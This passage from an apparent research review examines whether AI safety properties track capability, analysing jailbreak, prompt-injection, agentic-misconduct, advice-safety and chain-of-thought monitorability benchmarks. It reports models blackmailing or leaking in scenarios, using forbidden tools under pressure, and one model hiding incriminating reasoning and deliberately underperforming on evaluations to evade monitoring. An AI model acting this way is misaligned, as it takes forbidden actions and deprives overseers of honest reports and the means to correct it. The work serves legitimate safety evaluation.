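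Tan and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train seven sizes of Qwen2.5 on mathematics and study how performance scales. If their models from before and after training are available, another team could run the safety tests and the broader capability tests on them without training any models.

Each trained model is also worth testing with and without written reasoning. In the example at the start of this section, unsafe answers rose from 10% to 25% with reasoning off and to 27% with it on. The rise to 25% is the effect of the new parameters, and the further 2 points are the effect of writing out the reasoning. If most of the damage comes from writing out the reasoning, a developer can reduce it by turning reasoning off for risky requests, but damage from the new parameters requires further safety training.

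## Which safety properties are separable from capability

A safety property is separable from capability if models can gain or lose it without a matching change in capability. Nobody has run the full ladder experiment, so analysts have to use other comparisons to find out which properties are separable.

The weakest evidence that a safety property is separable from capability is a low raw correlation between the two across models from different developers. It suggests that more capable models aren't reliably safer, but a noisy safety test would give the same result. Better evidence is a correlation between two safety tests that remains after controlling for capability, since the tests then probably share something that the capability score leaves out. For reasoning RL, the best evidence is a safety change during training that doesn't track capability, such as a property that improves while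 capability falls, because it compares a model with its own earlier versions.

### An audit of agent-safety benchmarks

Most of the adjusted evidence comes from Wang and colleagues, who tested up to 22 models that nine developers released in 2024 and 2025. Their capability score combines MMLU and GPQA-Diamond. They ran four agent-safety benchmarks:

- R-Judge asks a model to label records of agents' behavior as safe or unsafe.
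- InjecAgent plants instructions in the text that an agent's tools return, and tests whether the agent follows them.
- AgentDojo also tests planted instructions, but only five models have results, too few for a useful correlation.
- AgentHarm gives an agent harmful tasks with several steps and scores how much of each task it completes.

They then compared the scores with results on three other tests. The first has 40 retail tasks, and the second has 100 decisions in fictional scenarios where the model could blackmail someone or leak information. The third puts 50 harmful requests into each of three jailbreak templates, which are published wordings designed to get past refusals.

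| Predictor | Retail task success | Avoiding blackmail and leaks | Resisting jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, raw correlation | +0.60 | −0.44 | +0.08 |
| AgentHarm, adjusted for capability | −0.23 | +0.13 | +0.72 |
| InjecAgent, adjusted for capability | +0.16 | +0.28 | +0.21 |
| R-Judge, adjusted for capability | −0.09 | +0.37 | −0.11 |

The figures are rank correlations across 19 to 21 models, and higher scores always mean better or safer behavior. The R-Judge row uses the share of safe records that a model labels as safe. Of the adjusted figures, only +0.72 is statistically significant.

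The capability score predicts task success but not safe conduct. Across the 20 models with both results, its correlation with task success is 1.00 higher than its correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaks (95% interval 0.49 to 1.48). The score is therefore informative despite its low correlations with safety. However, it covers only static knowledge, so the adjusted figures may still contain differences in planning or tool use.

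### Jailbreak resistance and refusal

With only 21 models, a correlation of +0.08 between capability and jailbreak resistance has an approximate 95% interval from −0.36 to +0.49. Wang and colleagues later extended this test to 41 models and got +0.34, with an interval from 0.03 to 0.60. The two results could differ by chance. Greater capability seems to bring at most a modest gain in jailbreak resistance. Noise from the choice of prompts can't explain the weak relation, since the jailbreak test has a reliability of 0.97.

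After adjusting for capability, AgentHarm and jailbreak resistance have a correlation of +0.72, which shows that models differ consistently in how readily they help with harm. The 95% interval, computed by resampling whole developers, is 0.17 to 0.97. The adjustment probably made little difference, because neither safety test is closely related to capability. AgentHarm's rank correlation with GPQA, for example, is only about 0.1 in the published scores for 18 models.

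The two tests agree partly because both score compliance with harmful requests. Wang and colleagues therefore treat the result as a sign that the tests measure the same property, not as evidence of general safety. A good AgentHarm score is weak evidence that a model will avoid blackmail and leaks, where the adjusted correlation is only +0.13.

Inability is another possible explanation, because AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe. The safest model on AgentHarm, Llama 3.1 8B, was also among the weakest on GPQA. But when Wang and colleagues replaced the AgentHarm score with the models' refusal rate on its tasks, the adjusted correlation was still +0.67.

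A general tendency to refuse doesn't seem to explain the agreement either, because AgentHarm scores had almost no adjusted correlation (−0.01) with refusals of the harmless prompts in XSTest. However, two models have no AgentHarm results. If both had scored 0.90 on safety, the correlation behind the agreement would fall to +0.46 and its interval would include zero.

Plain harmful requests are less informative for comparing models across developers because most models refuse nearly all of them. On the unsafe XSTest prompts, every model refused between 83% and 100%. The correlation between refusal rate and capability was −0.32 and not statistically significant.

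A low correlation across developers can also hide strong correlations within individual developers' models. For jailbreak resistance, the correlation with capability was +0.67 among Anthropic's models, +0.64 among OpenAI's and +0.80 among Qwen's, but −0.40 for each of Meta, Google and Mistral. Each figure rests on four to eight models. Even so, a near-zero published correlation across developers doesn't justify assuming a capability slope of zero for a ladder of model sizes. Among the four Qwen3 sizes that Lee and colleagues tested, for example, safety on harmful requests rose with every step in reasoning score.

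### Recognizing unsafe behavior

Whether R-Judge follows capability depends on how the analyst scores it. Its official score is F1, which combines two rates. Precision is the share of "unsafe" labels that are correct, and recall is the share of unsafe records that the model labels "unsafe". The formula is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Of the 571 records, 301 are unsafe. A program that always answers "unsafe" has a precision of 0.527 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 0.690. That is higher than the F1 of five of the 21 models with valid results. Reasoning RL could therefore raise a model's F1 by making it answer "unsafe" more often, even if the model got no better at telling safe records from unsafe ones.

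F1 has a correlation of +0.76 with MMLU, but the share of safe records that a model labels correctly has a correlation of only +0.16. Depending on the metric, an analyst could present recognition of unsafe behavior as closely tied to capability or nearly independent of it. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on safe and unsafe records, is a better choice because a model that gives every record the same label scores only 0.5. Its correlation with MMLU is +0.71, so overall skill at this task seems to increase with capability.

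The sample of models matters as much as the metric. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of +0.85 between MMLU and correct labels on safe records in the first nine models they tested, but only +0.16 in 20 models. The correlation between correct labels on safe records and AgentHarm was −0.64 in seven models, which suggested a trade-off, but +0.02 in 18. When they drew random sets of seven from those 18 models, a quarter of the sets had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. Most model-size ladders have no more than seven models, so a correlation this strong between two safety scores on a ladder is weak evidence that the two are related.

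Invalid output is the main difficulty on InjecAgent. The share of valid responses ranged from 38.7% to 100% and tended to be higher for more capable models (+0.55). Llama 3.1 8B gave valid responses to only 116 of 300 items and resisted the planted instructions in 31.9% of those. Its score would be 73.7% if every invalid response counted as safe and 12.3% if every one counted as a successful attack. How invalid responses were counted didn't change the main conclusions across the whole set of models, but it could easily change the result for the smallest model in a size ladder.

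### Misconduct by agents

Avoiding blackmail and leaks had a correlation of −0.44 with capability across the original 21 models (interval −0.85 to +0.09). Adding 19 newer models weakened the correlation to −0.16 (interval −0.54 to +0.22), and among the newer models alone it was +0.07. Wang and colleagues planned the expansion after seeing earlier results and treat all their analyses as exploratory. The data don't establish that more capable models misbehave more, but they make it unlikely that capability alone brings a large improvement.

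The differences between developers are much larger. Among three models with capability scores of about 0.8, o3-mini avoided misconduct 99% of the time, Grok 4.3 70% and DeepSeek-V3 19%. Such gaps could come from safety training, but also from agentic abilities that MMLU and GPQA don't measure.

*PropensityBench* tries to measure an agent's choices independently of its ability. Each of its 5,874 tasks gives the agent two tools for the job, one safe and one that the instructions forbid because of its harmful consequences. The forbidden tool needs no input, so even a weak model can use it and is unlikely to seem restrained just because it lacks ability. The safe tool always returns an error. The agent then receives up to twelve messages that increase the pressure on it, for example by shortening the deadline. The main result is the share of tasks in which the agent uses the forbidden tool at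 any point.

Across 12 models, that share averaged 18.6% without pressure and 46.9% under the full sequence of messages. Under pressure it ranged from 10.5% for OpenAI's o3 to 79.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. When asked whether they were allowed to use the forbidden tool, the models answered no in more than 99% of cases, which supports the view that the benchmark measures propensity rather than understanding.

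The reported correlation of 0.10 between safety and LMArena ratings is weak support for separability, because with 12 models the 95% interval runs from about −0.50 to +0.64. The models' safety ranking also depends on the test conditions. Gemini 2.0 Flash was the third safest model without pressure, using the forbidden tool in 3.7% of tasks, but the second least safe under pressure, at 77.8%. Giving the forbidden tool a harmless-sounding name raised o4-mini's rate of using it from 15.8% to 59.3%, even though the warning about its consequences stayed the same. A capability slope estimated under one set of conditions therefore may not hold under another.

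### Safe advice

*HearsayBench* (Iranmanesh, Lotfi et al., 2026) tested whether models give safe advice to people who can't use the obvious options, such as a stateless person who risks detention by going to the police. The researchers wrote 400 requests for help that hint at such constraints without stating them. A judge model rated the replies of 15 models from 1 to 5 on several scales, including how well the model understood the situation, whether the person could act on the advice, and how safe the advice was.

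Iranmanesh and colleagues conclude that safety does not follow capability. No model averaged more than 3.08 on safety, while the best score for understanding was 4.41. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on whether people could act on its advice, but 0.09 points lower on safety.

Their scores support this conclusion only among the strongest models. The understanding score, a rough measure of capability, has a rank correlation with safety of +0.85 across all 15 models but only +0.04 among the eight that score highest on understanding. The four weakest models scored about 2 on safety, while the top eight scored between 2.80 and 3.08. Safety may rise with capability and then level off, or the top eight may be too similar to reveal a relation. The same judge rated understanding and safety from the same replies, which could inflate the correlation across all the models.

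A single safety score can be misleading. GPT-6.1-Sol, for example, scored 0.75 points higher than GPT-5.5 on avoiding physical harm, but only 0.23 points higher on avoiding social harm, such as punishment by the user's family or employer. More capable models may find it easier to recognize a physical danger than to work out how a particular family or employer will react.

### Monitorability during reasoning RL

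Monitorability is the degree to which a model's written reasoning reveals what drives its answer. Developers want to read this reasoning to catch misconduct before a model acts. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) provides the most direct evidence in this section because it tracks monitorability during reasoning RL.

Most of the tests add a hint to a question and look for cases where the hint changes the model's answer. A second model, the monitor, reads the reasoning and judges whether the hint influenced the answer. The score is the share of influenced answers that the monitor detects multiplied by the share of uninfluenced answers that it correctly clears. If these are 80% and 75%, the score is 0.60. Unlike R-Judge's F1, this score is 0 for a monitor that flags every answer, because such a monitor clears none of the uninfluenced ones.

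Xiong and colleagues trained two models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and Qwen3-4B, on different kinds of data, usually for 800 steps. They rewarded only answer correctness and format. Both models could already write long reasoning, so the experiment measures the effect of further RL. The table averages the two models' results over tests in science, code and general knowledge.

| Training data | Largest gain in steps 0–300 | Further change in steps 300–800 |
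|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All four kinds | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| All except instruction following | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The early gains are somewhat inflated because they use the best score in the first 300 steps, which chance variation tends to raise. The differences between kinds of data are still useful. Adding instruction-following data helped even late in training. Xiong and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B for 600 steps on the recipe without such data, then for another 600 steps on instruction following alone. The peak score was 0.639, compared with 0.542 for the original recipe without instruction following.

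Changes in capability don't explain changes in monitorability well. In the 1.5B model, the two rose together in mathematics but often moved in opposite directions elsewhere. In the 4B model, their correlation was negative in mathematics and positive in code. Training the 1.5B model on instruction following made its reasoning easier to monitor, while its performance on the capability benchmarks fell substantially.

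The reverse also happened when Xiong and colleagues raised the 1.5B model's maximum response length during mathematics training from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens. The model's performance improved slightly, but its average monitorability was 0.29 instead of 0.36. At least in small models, monitorability can therefore rise without a gain in capability and fall despite one.

Monitorability is not completely independent of capability. Training on very hard problems produced both lower performance and lower monitorability (0.21, compared with 0.39 for easy problems). Models also revealed less on harder test questions. If training makes a fixed set of questions easier for a model, its monitorability score could rise for that reason alone. An analyst should check for this by comparing scores on questions that were about equally difficult for the model before and after training.

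A high monitorability score doesn't guarantee that the written reasoning produced the answer. Attention weights suggest that as monitorability rose, the models' answers tended to draw more on the prompt and less on the written reasoning. A model might mention a hint correctly while its answer depends little on the rest of what it wrote. Xiong and colleagues tested this by changing the end of the reasoning and checking whether the answer changed. The results agreed closely with the monitorability scores for the 4B model, but less consistently for the 1.5B model.

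### Model size, reasoning length and GPT-6 Astra

The monitorability score that Xiong and colleagues used comes from Guan and colleagues' *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025), which identifies reasoning length as an important influence on monitorability. Developers often let users control this length through a reasoning-effort setting. Comparing models at different settings can therefore confuse the effect of effort with that of training, unless the analyst compares responses of similar length.

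Training a model to reason in fewer tokens does not always make it harder to monitor. In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026), models trained this way usually became less consistent across related questions, but they kept acknowledging what had influenced their answers even when they wrote much less.

*Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) reports that larger models follow their written steps more closely, regardless of their later training. This would help a monitor, but a model can follow its written steps and still omit its reasons for choosing them.

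In the most prominent recent case, however, monitorability decreased from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most capable broadly released model at the time, according to the company's *Safety overview* (2026). Astra was better at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being detected. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model card as reporting lower monitorability "across most output token lengths", so shorter reasoning is unlikely to explain the whole decrease.

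Over the same step, Astra became more resistant to jailbreaks and received about half as many flags for serious misconduct in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. A single safety average would have hidden the loss of monitorability. But these are a developer's own results for two models that differ in many ways, including new safety training, so they can't show what effect reasoning RL or capability had.

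Monitorability could be nearly unrelated to capability in small models and still decline in very capable ones, so the results from small models may not extend to larger ones. Controlling one's own written reasoning is itself an ability, and a model with 1.5 or 4 billion parameters may have little of it.

### Honesty, sycophancy, truthfulness and calibration

Honesty can seem separable from capability or not, depending on how it is defined. On MASK, which tests whether models lie under pressure, scale alone did not make models more honest. *HearsayBench* rates whether a model admits uncertainty and avoids promising help that the situation rules out. In its published scores, honesty has a rank correlation of 0.98 with understanding. This is unsurprising because a model has to understand the situation to know which promises are false. The judge's general impression of a reply may also have influenced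 both ratings.

For sycophancy, truthfulness and calibration, the main evidence is still the 2024 correlations from Ren and colleagues. Avoiding sycophancy had a strong negative correlation with capability, so it isn't independent of capability. If that slope also held on a ladder of model sizes, the regression would predict more sycophancy after a capability gain, and a more capable model whose sycophancy stayed the same would show a positive adjusted change. TruthfulQA scores rose closely with capability. Calibration appeared separable when measured by RMS calibration error, but not by the Brier score.

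In the table below, the direction is how safety changes as capability rises, and the confidence rating applies to that direction. The ratings are judgments based on the grade of evidence and the number, age and variety of the models.

| Property | Grade of evidence | Direction | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal of plain harmful requests | Change during RL, but at only two sizes of chat model | Improves with size in Qwen3; worsened slightly after reasoning RL in Qwen2.5 chat models | Low |
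| Jailbreak resistance | Adjusted association | Flat or modest improvement across developers; varies within them | Moderate |
| Honesty under pressure | Negative raw correlation | No improvement from scale alone; some newer models are much more honest than the trend predicts | Moderate |
| Avoiding sycophancy | Negative raw correlation | Worsens | Low, because the models are old |
| Avoiding agentic misconduct | Low raw correlation | No clear direction; large differences between developers | Moderate that there is no large improvement |
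| Monitorability | Change during RL that capability does not track | Depends on training data; may worsen in very capable models | Moderate for small models, low for large ones |
| Calibration | Low raw correlation for RMS calibration error | Roughly flat | Low to moderate |
| Truthfulness | High raw correlation, so no evidence of separability | Improves | Moderate |
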